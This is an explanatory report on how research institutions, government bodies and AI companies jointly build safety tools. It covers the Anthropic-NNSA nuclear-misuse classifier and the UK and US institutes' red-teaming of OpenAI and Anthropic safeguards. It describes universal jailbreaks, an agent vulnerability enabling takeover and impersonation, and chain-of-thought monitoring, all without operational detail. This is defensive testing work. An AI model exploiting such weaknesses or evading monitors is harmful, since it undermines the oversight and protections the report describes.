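# How research institutions and companies develop AI safety technology together

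## What it means to develop AI safety technology jointly

AI safety technology consists of the tools and methods that keep AI systems from causing harm. It includes safeguards that prevent or detect harmful use or behaviour, tests that expose dangerous abilities, and tools and methods from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. AI developers (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train their own general-purpose models) build much of this technology themselves. In joint development, a research institution (a university, public laboratory, government institute or non-profit research body) helps to build it. For example, Anthropic worked with the US nuclear security agency and the Energy Department's laboratories on a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from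 harmless ones. Anthropic said it collaborated because the sensitivity of information about nuclear weapons makes it hard for a private company to assess the risk alone.

### What each side holds

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Many developers keep these private and sell access through an interface that takes in text and returns text. This is enough for many experiments, but some interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, requires the weights themselves, as does some alignment research, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Models that anyone can download fill part of this gap, but they don't give outsiders the developer's unreleased models, computing power, engineers or records of what users type. Those records matter because a classifier that does well on conversations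 its makers wrote may do badly on real ones, and nobody can check this without the company's usage data.

Developers share some of their resources. *After the Award* (2026) considered 15 programmes through which academics and non-profit researchers might obtain advanced models or computing. Ten met its criteria, and AI laboratories ran six of them. But a programme can count researchers as having access even if their university cannot clear an account for the data they want to use, or if they never manage to activate their credits. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides what outside testers need into access to the model, information about it, and time. A partner helping to build safety technology probably needs at least as much of each.

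Research institutions have knowledge that a company cannot get simply by hiring people, including some that is classified and some that is clinical, such as how people in a suicidal crisis talk. They also have time for work that does not end in a product. *R2B Contracts* (Anderson, Coblitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that many British universities apply to research contracts. The work must aim at new findings, its outcome must be uncertain, the university must be able to publish within a reasonable time, and the public benefit must be more than incidental. A company paying for research, however, tends to want predictable results and often wants to keep them to itself.

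Joint development also makes university researchers less independent. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) makes the strong claim that profit incentives structurally conflict with rigorous safety research on systems already in use, and cites lawsuits alleging that Character.ai's companion bots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Allegations in a lawsuit are weak evidence about what companies choose to research, but a finding about a product is more credible when it comes from someone whose salary does not depend on that product. A university that helped build a safeguard is therefore a less convincing judge of whether it works.

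### Why a company may build too little alone

Suppose a safeguard costs 10 to develop and is worth 4 to each of five AI developers, all of whom can use it once it exists. A company that builds it alone spends 10 to gain 4, so none does. If the five split the cost equally, each spends 2 to gain 4.

Agreement is hard to reach because every company would prefer to stay out and let the others pay. If two of the five stay out, the other three can still pay 3.33 each and come out slightly ahead, while the two get the safeguard for free. But if three stay out, the remaining two would have to pay 5 each, so they give up.

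Real safety research shares the two features that matter in the example. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) identifies them as spillovers, or benefits to people who did not pay, and fixed upfront costs. The paper suggests that exploratory safety research may be undersupplied for this reason, and public research grants have the same rationale.

Pooling money among rivals does not always solve the problem, because many harms fall on people who are neither the company nor its customers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of victims of non-consensual intimate imagery, who suffer psychological and social harm. If the safeguard in the invented example still cost 10 but was worth 1 to each company and 30 to the public, the five companies together would spend 10 to gain 5, so they would not fund it. Somebody would have to bring in public money or compel the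 companies to pay. Competition also discourages safety work, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one developer supplies an AI model to several competing firms, which bear the cost of the model's mistakes. The developer first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee. A safer model helps every client, so the return on the developer's investment rises with the number of clients, but the developer keeps only part of that return. Under a flat subscription fee, its share equals its bargaining power. With a bargaining power of one half, it pays for all of its safety work and collects half of what the work is worth to the clients. When this leaves investment below the level that would maximise the industry's profit,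 the clients would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they don't because each bargains separately. The client firms themselves generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because they compete with one another on safety.

The main objection to the underinvestment argument is that developers may invest in safety because clients pay more for a safer product. In Tsoy's model, this can happen even though the developer faces no reputational damage or liability when its AI system fails. A travel agency, for example, has reason to pay more for a chatbot that won't give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Much safety technology sells for the same reason, and the developer needs no partner to make it, so a joint project would mostly add negotiation.

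Nobody has shown how large the remaining gap is. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking and that the concern rested on economic theory and evidence from other fields. Tsoy's later work is also theoretical and leaves out catastrophic risks. The argument looks strongest for tools that largely benefit rivals or the public. One response is for rivals to do safety research together, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes, though competition law limits what they may agree on. Cost is only one motive for a partnership. Anthropic, for example, lacked knowledge about nuclear risks that it could not have gained by spending more of its own money.

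### Forms of agreement, from loose to close

A gift creates the fewest obligations for either side. The company pays, and the researchers decide what to do. Under Harvard's *Gift vs. Sponsored Research Policy*, a donor may name an area of research but does not prescribe a plan of work, receives no deliverables and can rarely recover the money; accountability is "more moral than legal". A grant is more binding. Columbia's *Distinguishing Gifts from Sponsored Projects* explains that the funder usually gets nothing of value in return but keeps some control, and the university must meet conditions to be entitled to the money. However, Boston University's *What's the Difference Between a Corporate Gift and Corporate Sponsored Research?* warns that companies use "gift", "grant" and "sponsored research" in different senses, so one has to read the terms.

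Under industrial membership, several companies each pay a fee to join a university programme. Stanford's *Establishment of Industrial Affiliates and Related Membership-Supported Programs* (1982, last revised in 2019) lets members suggest topics, but the faculty choose them and direct the research. A member can pay extra to support a particular area, though the programme's director still decides how to spend the money. Results go to both members and the public, and no member gets special rights to intellectual property. The company is bound by a standard agreement and the fee. Stanford also tells its programmes not to discount the fee in return for non-cash contributions, which would stop an AI developer from offering computing time in place of part of the fee. Not all memberships fund research. The University-Industry Demonstration Partnership (UIDP, 2017) distinguishes programmes that mainly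 introduce companies to academics from those that pool most of the fees for research, often with an industry board to advise on it.

In sponsored research, a company pays a university for a particular project. The two sides negotiate the plan, and the university's researchers carry it out under a binding contract. Harvard expects such a contract to name the key staff, set a budget and a period of work, and require progress reports, and the sponsor can end the agreement or demand repayment if the university does not carry out the plan. The university promises to do the work but does not guarantee findings. Anderson and colleagues describe a common compromise on publication, in which the company may read a paper in advance, remove its own confidential information, and delay publication for a limited time, such as three months, while it files for a patent. A sponsored project counts as joint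 development only if the company also contributes something besides money, such as engineers, data or a model.

A memorandum of understanding doesn't fit neatly into this sequence because it can commit two whole organisations to a common direction but is usually not legally binding. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *T2 Mechanisms* classes it among the informal tools of US government laboratories. The consortium's agreement with a group of universities, ORAU and the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Memorandum of Understanding*, calls itself a "non-binding partnership". Normally each side pays its own costs, and the partners settle who directs what in any later contracts.

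A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a US contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. According to *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the institute may contribute staff, facilities and equipment but not money, while its partner may contribute all four. Most of the Energy Department's laboratories must recover their full costs, so the partner's money often pays for the laboratory's share of the work too. A Department of Energy order (2016) allows a partner to bear the whole cost only if it also collaborates. The two sides work to an agreed plan, and the contract can protect confidential results from disclosure for up to five years.

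A consortium puts many organisations under common terms, and the contract determines who directs it. In NIST's *Dietary Supplement Laboratory Quality Assurance Program Consortium Cooperative Research and Development Agreement*, an example from food testing, NIST supervises the research plan and gives members no money. An appendix lists the equipment, materials and people that each party will provide. A member owes only what its own appendix lists, so its obligations can be modest.

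The closest arrangement is an independent institute with several funders. Companies, sometimes together with a government, pay for a separate body with its own staff and a board that chooses the research. The institute's charter and the funding agreements bind the parties. One example is the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the motor industry and its US regulator. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a similar but compulsory arrangement for AI. If the law required developers to insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, it would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research. This would also deal with the absentees in the invented example.

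### Testing, purchase and regulation

Technology is developed jointly when more than one party helps make it, and none of these contracts guarantees that, even when its name suggests it. The Naval Postgraduate School's *CRADAs* describes a "limited purpose" CRADA in which a laboratory and a company exchange equipment, data or materials and then each do their own research.

Buying research is not the same as developing it jointly. *Guide to Partnering with DOE's National Laboratories* (Furey, Stolworthy and colleagues, 2016) contrasts the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with a "fee for service" contract, under which a client pays an Energy Department laboratory to carry out defined tasks. One reason to prefer a fee-for-service contract is that the client can often keep the resulting data private indefinitely.

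Testing is harder to separate from joint development. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail so that someone can repair it. This is testing if outside experts only report the failures and the company repairs them alone, but it becomes joint development if the experts help design the repair. A partnership can move from testing to joint development, as Anthropic's did when it went from assessing nuclear risks to building the classifier. Regulation is easier to separate, because an authority sets a standard and the company decides on its own how to meet it.

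### Background and foreground intellectual property

Partners who make something together have to keep track of what belonged to whom. UIDP's *Intellectual Property Concerns* distinguishes background intellectual property, which a partner already had or created independently of the project, from foreground intellectual property, which the project produces.

Suppose a hospital's researchers have written a method for rating suicide risk from a person's own words, and an AI company has a language model. Together they train a classifier that spots users in danger. The method and the model they brought to the project are background, and the classifier they made together is foreground. Even if the company owns the classifier outright, it may not be able to operate it without permission to use the hospital's method, which the classifier applies every time it runs. UIDP says research contracts need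 clauses on background property because the use of new results may depend on something that a partner or an outsider already controls.

Definitions of foreground property vary in ways that matter for software. UIDP's *Contract Accord 6* (2019) limits it to potentially patentable inventions and covers copyright and software in separate clauses, so the conversations that the partners wrote to train the classifier might fall outside it. The European Union's research programme uses a much broader definition. FFG's *Project results and intellectual property in Horizon Europe* explains that "results" means every output of a project, including data and know-how, whether or not the law can protect it. The contract and, in some countries, statute determine which partner owns the foreground.

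## The nuclear-misuse classifier built by Anthropic and the US nuclear security agency

Anthropic's nuclear classifier grew out of the National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA) testing of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. The NNSA, an agency within the US Energy Department, looks after the country's nuclear stockpile and employs specialists in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In April 2024 it began red teaming Claude to see whether the models would help someone build a nuclear weapon. About a year later the agency and Anthropic started developing the classifier together, and Anthropic announced it in August 2025.

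Harmful nuclear conversations are hard to tell from harmless ones because reactors and weapons depend on the same physics. A filter that stopped Claude from discussing uranium would be easy to write, but it would also stop engineering students from using Claude for their coursework. Anthropic wanted a tool that would allow discussions of energy, medicine and policy and flag the few conversations in which someone seemed to be trying to develop a weapon.

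### From red teaming to a classifier

The agency tested Claude in a top secret environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most capable available) in such a setting. The testers began with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to end in February 2025. The secure setting presumably let them compare Claude's answers with classified knowledge, which Anthropic's own staff could not have done.

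Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found, because the subject was too sensitive. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't tell whether Claude ever gave anyone useful help with a weapon, and so can't judge how much Claude needed a further safeguard.

After a year of these tests, the NNSA used what it had learned to draw up a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may concern weapons development. Anthropic stresses that the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company. This was probably the agency's most valuable contribution, because it let engineers build a tool from the agency's conclusions without access to the secret information behind them.

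Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff then turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen. To test it, they generated hundreds of synthetic prompts, some worrying and others harmless. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the process. Finally, it deployed the classifier on part of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its existing safeguards.

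Anthropic's staff did the engineering, but the NNSA's indicators, example prompts and corrections all shaped the finished tool, so the project went beyond testing.

### Testing a tool when both sides have secrets

Anthropic found the technical work easier than reconciling the needs of a security agency and a private company. The obvious way to measure the classifier was to have nuclear experts label real Claude conversations and see how often the classifier agreed, but this would have required Anthropic to show its users' conversations to a government agency. The NNSA could instead have written test questions from its classified knowledge, but it would then have had to show them to Anthropic.

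Synthetic prompts avoided both problems. The NNSA gave Anthropic examples that the agency was free to share, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more. Because no user had written these prompts, Anthropic could send them to the agency without breaching anyone's privacy. The agency's experts could then use all their knowledge, including classified information, to check the labels. If the classifier marked a synthetic conversation about reactor safety as harmful, for example, an expert could say the label was wrong without explaining what a dangerous conversation would contain.

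Every correction reveals a little about where the agency draws the line. A few hundred corrections probably reveal very little, but an agency might hesitate to provide a million.

A more serious weakness is that Anthropic built the classifier from the agency's indicators and also generated the test prompts from the agency's examples. A high score therefore shows mainly that the classifier follows the agency's guidance. If the NNSA left a warning sign off the list because it was too sensitive to share, the classifier would not be designed to detect it, and the test prompts probably would not include it. Anthropic's engineers would not know about the omission, though the agency's experts might.

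A classifier usually does better on the prompts its makers used to revise it than on new ones. Anthropic says it repeatedly tested and revised the classifier, but it does not specify whether the published scores come from prompts that played no part in the revisions.

### What the test results support

In preliminary testing, the classifier labelled 96.2% of prompts correctly. It detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, missing 5.2%, and flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first reported the 5.2% as harmless conversations labelled harmful, but later corrected this. The difference is important because a missed conversation may help someone build a weapon, while a false flag may expose an innocent user to suspicion.

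FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of synthetic prompts at more than 300. Anthropic did not publish how many were harmful, but the number can be estimated from the error rates. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, and they made up 3.8% of all labels and 5.2% of the labels on harmful prompts. About 73% of the prompts must therefore have been harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

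Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish that false flags are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would still get all 80 right about one time in twenty, so by the usual 95% standard the test is compatible with a false-positive rate (the share of harmless conversations flagged) of up to about 4%. With 220 harmful prompts, the measured detection rate of 94.8% is compatible with a true rate between roughly 91% and 97%. Both calculations make the generous assumption that the prompts resemble what people really type.

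The overall accuracy figure is the least informative of the three, because it depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. A classifier that flagged everything would have scored about 73% on this test. In real use, nearly all nuclear conversations are harmless, so a classifier that flagged nothing would be right almost every time.

Because harmful conversations are rare, even a small false-positive rate can also produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose that 1 nuclear conversation in 10,000 is harmful (an invented figure) and that the classifier examines a million of them. At the measured detection rate, it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful conversations. The table shows how many harmless ones it would also flag.

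| False-positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | about 40,000 | 95 | 99.8% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 95 | 99.1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 91% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 51% |

Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, about 99% of the flags would be false. For only about half to be false, the classifier could flag no more than one harmless conversation in 10,000. Showing that it met this standard would take about 30,000 realistic, harmless prompts without a single error. Anthropic wrote that its result suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning", but the test was far too small to support that.

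A flag therefore isn't proof of bad intent, and a person or an automated system has to check flagged conversations again. The classifier is still useful, because narrowing a million conversations to 10,000 removes 99% of the work of reviewing them. Its true false-positive rate may also be well below 1%.

### Performance on real conversations

When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some real conversations with Claude about the news as potential misuse. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second step called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. With the extra context, this step correctly identified the conversations as discussions of current events.

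A second step can make a weak signal usable. Suppose that, in the example above with a 1% false-positive rate, the second step dismissed 99% of the false flags and kept all 95 real ones. About 100 false flags would remain, so reviewers would examine fewer than 200 cases instead of about 10,000. But Anthropic has not published error rates for its second step, which may also dismiss some harmful conversations. For example, a user could try to make a dangerous request look like a discussion of the news.

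Anthropic's best evidence that the classifier catches real attempts comes from some of its own red teamers. They sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts during routine tests, without knowing that the classifier was running, and it flagged the prompts. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the red teamers were not trying to test the classifier. But Anthropic does not say how many prompts they sent or whether the classifier missed any. The red teamers also had no reason to disguise their prompts from a classifier they did not know about, whereas someone seeking a weapon would.

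Anthropic said the classifier performed well in real-world use but acknowledged that actual traffic was "more complex and surprising" than its test prompts. Outsiders can't check how well it performed because only the company sees the traffic.

The classifier's protection also depends on how much traffic it is applied to. Anthropic applied it to an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic. If that share were one tenth, the classifier would catch at most about one in ten harmful conversations, even if it made no errors. A person who kept returning to the subject would be more likely to be detected, unless they had found a wording that the classifier missed and kept using it.

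### Sharing the approach with other developers

A safeguard on Claude does little good if people can get the same help from another company's model. Anthropic therefore promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, in the hope that others would build similar safeguards with the NNSA. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

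The engineering may well be easy to copy, because classifiers are a familiar technology and testing with synthetic prompts needs no special equipment. Getting the agency's help would be harder. Another developer would need the NNSA's indicators and would want the agency's experts to check its labels. The developer would also have to test the classifier on its own traffic, because its users may phrase things differently or use the model for different kinds of work.

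Still, most of the work has to be done only once. The NNSA spent a year testing before it could write the list, and a second company would not have to wait for that. Companies acting separately would tend to underfund such work, but here a public agency did much of the expensive part.

### The order to stop using Anthropic's technology

In late 2024, Axios asked whether safety testing partnerships of this kind would continue under the new president. This one continued and produced the classifier seven months after Donald Trump took office. A dispute between Anthropic and a different government department later caused problems for the partnership.

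The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, after the company refused to drop these limits, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that most agencies had to stop at once, while the Pentagon got six months to remove Claude from its systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the US government usually applies to companies linked to foreign adversaries.

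An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*) that the Energy Department responded by reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. The statement did not mention the classifier or the red teaming. Other parts of the government moved faster; the Federal Communications Commission, for instance, cancelled a trial of Claude on 11 March.

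Research laboratories were unsure whether they could still use Claude after Hegseth announced on social media that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this could have barred a laboratory with a military contract from using Claude even to summarise papers. R&D World's *Can your lab still use Claude?* describes compliance teams freezing new uses of Claude and keeping separate accounts for separate contracts while they worked out what the rule covered. The Pentagon's formal order in March was narrower and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

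The order applied to federal agencies, so it gave Anthropic no reason to switch off the classifier, which the company runs on its own traffic. It could affect red teaming, however, because NNSA staff have to use Claude to test it. If they stopped, Anthropic would lose its source of new indicators and the experts who check its labels. The company could still correct obvious mistakes by itself, such as flags on news discussions, but it would find it much harder to tell whether a new model had learned something dangerous that the old list of indicators did not cover.

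Anthropic and the agency may already have finished building the classifier together by then. After the president launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science, in November 2025, Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership with the Energy Department and listed the classifier among their past projects. But when Anthropic first presented the classifier, it said the agency was still evaluating its models. So the order probably threatened continued testing and updates more than any development still under way.

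### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in that case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", which does not describe a company that openly enforces its contract terms. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Her ruling addressed broader federal restrictions as well as the Pentagon's designation, and she made the injunction permanent.

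On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law at issue, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

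The designation still in effect applies to the Pentagon's systems and contracts. It does not appear to prevent the NNSA from working with Anthropic, because the agency is part of the Energy Department. However, a laboratory that also serves the Pentagon may have to avoid using Claude for that work.

The majority's reasoning could matter more for joint safety work than the designation. Many safeguards work by training a model to refuse, and the court has now accepted that such training can make a supplier a security risk, whatever its intentions. In this case, the customer had rejected the restrictions. The NNSA, by contrast, helped design the nuclear classifier, which makes a government objection hard to imagine, though departments can disagree. A safeguard that one department helped build may hinder another's work. Before adding such restrictions, a developer might sensibly ask for written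 agreement from every department that uses its model.

### Relations since the order

The government resumed dealing with Anthropic well before the courts ruled. The White House led the reconciliation, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), though a new clash had taken the company's models offline by June. Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* found that Anthropic became a federal contractor again on 12 June and that the Federal Communications Commission restarted its trial of Claude in July, for $1.

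The White House also made an exception for the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency separate from the NNSA. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the New York Times, reports that the president's chief of staff personally approved the arrangement. Unlike its rivals' current models, Anthropic's newest model could run on the older chips in the agency's classified networks. The contract then being finalised left out the "any lawful use" wording that had caused the original dispute, and it barred the model from processing Americans' data. The administration was evidently willing to accept limits from Anthropic when it needed the model badly enough.

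By October the Energy Department was working publicly with Anthropic. On 8 October the company pledged $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, which the department oversees. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists Anthropic among eleven companies whose contributions will go to the programme's consortium of agencies and industry partners. *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company agreed later that month to give federal, state and local governments a 40% discount on Claude.

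Given these agreements, the Energy Department is unlikely to still be avoiding Anthropic's technology altogether. They are weaker evidence about the nuclear work, because the Genesis money supports research in fields such as energy, health and space, and the discount is a sales agreement. It is unclear how the department's review ended, or whether NNSA staff are testing Anthropic's current models, which are far more capable than the ones they examined in 2024.

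## Government institutes and AI developers working on safeguards together

The NNSA helped one company with one danger, but two other government bodies work with several AI developers on a wider range of threats, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, has researchers who specialise in attacking AI systems so that developers can strengthen them. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its work with developers predates the new name.

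### The American agreements

The US institute made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum of understanding with each company, under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce a model's risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with AISI. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company could probably have withheld a model without breaking a contract.

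On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can test what a model can do as well as what its safeguards allow. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

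Neither announcement includes the text of the agreements, so outsiders can't tell what the renegotiation changed, how long before a release CAISI receives a model, whether CAISI needs the company's consent to publish, or how either side can withdraw. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that companies don't have to fix the problems CAISI finds.

The government has said equally little about its general rules for testing. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

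Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it and NIST will together develop frameworks, datasets and workflows for tests that probe AI systems for unexpected behaviour and misuse. That would clearly be joint development, but in May 2026 it was still a plan.

### The British agreements

Microsoft announced a partnership with UK AISI on the same day. They will develop methods for evaluating dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, and study how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* lists the same aims but doesn't give the terms of the partnership.

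More is public about Google DeepMind, whose models AISI has tested since 2023. In December 2025 the British government published the full text of a broad agreement with the company, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). It runs for 36 months, is not legally binding and creates no financial commitments. Google DeepMind is to give AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models, though the text does not define the phrase. It also discusses a possible "Gemini for Government" offer for British departments, and says that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competitions for government contracts. This is a sensible precaution, because the government is both inspecting the company's products and considering buying them.

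A separate memorandum between AISI and Google DeepMind covers research. Neither side's announcement gives its text, but Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, say that the company will share models, data and ideas, and that the partners will publish together. They will study how to monitor a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), the social and emotional effects of AI, and its effects on the economy. The work on monitoring could lead directly to a safeguard, because a monitor might detect a harmful plan in the reasoning before the model acts on it. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* includes monitoring and economic effects among the initial areas of research, but not social and emotional effects.

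### How the 2025 repairs worked

In 2025, both institutes helped OpenAI and Anthropic find and fix weaknesses in their safeguards. This is the best-documented work under any of these agreements, and the two companies published their accounts of it on the same day in September.

OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) unusually deep access to test its safeguards against biological misuse. In May, AISI started looking for ways around these safeguards, including those in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with certain restrictions removed, and its internal rules on what counts as misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off some protections during the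 tests so that AISI could examine others separately, and it stopped its systems from banning AISI's accounts.

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards). According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institutes could test models with full, partial, or no protection. They also received descriptions of the safeguards and their known weaknesses, and saw the scores the classifiers gave each attempt. These scores help testers find weaknesses faster because they distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts, while an ordinary attacker learns only whether an attempt worked.

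The institutes reported their findings as they worked. OpenAI and AISI met about once a week, and AISI's findings led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Anthropic and its partners were in daily contact during critical periods.

OpenAI responded by changing its products, correcting how it enforced its policies, and training some classifiers further. AISI had found a set of universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, and OpenAI used them to improve its monitoring system and measure the improvement. Anthropic fixed some weaknesses one at a time, but after one universal jailbreak it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness, because a narrow fix would have left it open to similar attacks.

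After each round of fixes, testing began again. OpenAI used the previous results to build special configurations for AISI, so the findings changed both the product and the next test.

In July, CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. In some circumstances, they could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent could access during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but after further work it developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

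According to OpenAI, AISI judged that OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no success rates from before and after the repairs, and the protection also depends on how reliably the company acts on warnings.

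Both institutes confirmed that the work took place, but NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refer readers to the companies' posts for the details. The companies therefore largely decided which failures the public heard about. They had both a good security reason and an obvious commercial reason to leave out flaws they had not yet repaired.

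### Where testing became joint development

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent was mainly testing. It found flaws, and OpenAI repaired them. AISI's work with OpenAI went further, because technical staff from both sides discussed how to address particular problems. OpenAI still did the engineering, but it relied on AISI's attacks to improve its monitors.

Anthropic's restructured safeguard is harder to classify because the government testers prompted the change, but Anthropic does not say that they helped design the replacement. It credits both institutes with improving its broader methods, including what evidence it should require and how it should monitor models after release. The NNSA contributed more directly to the nuclear classifier, which Anthropic built from the agency's list of indicators.

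An institute is a more credible judge of the next version if it leaves repairs to the company. But an institute that knows why an attack worked may also know the best repair, and keeping that from the engineers would be wasteful.

CAISI's clearest case of joint development is DualChem, a test it developed with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and the systems for running them. They worked under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) announced in February 2025, and DualChem, published in October 2026, was the first result. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either good or harmful purposes. Scale knew how to build tests, while the government contributed its knowledge of the risks and chose chemistry as the subject.

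Scale tested about 30 advanced models on the questions. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered anyway. Models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although the researchers had expected them to. DualChem can show developers that their models' judgement is poor, but each developer still has to work out how to improve it.

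### Testing a model without seeing it

Scale kept the DualChem data private so that models could not learn the answers in training. This makes it awkward to test a model that is also private, because normally either the developer gives the evaluator its model or the evaluator sends the questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could read them.

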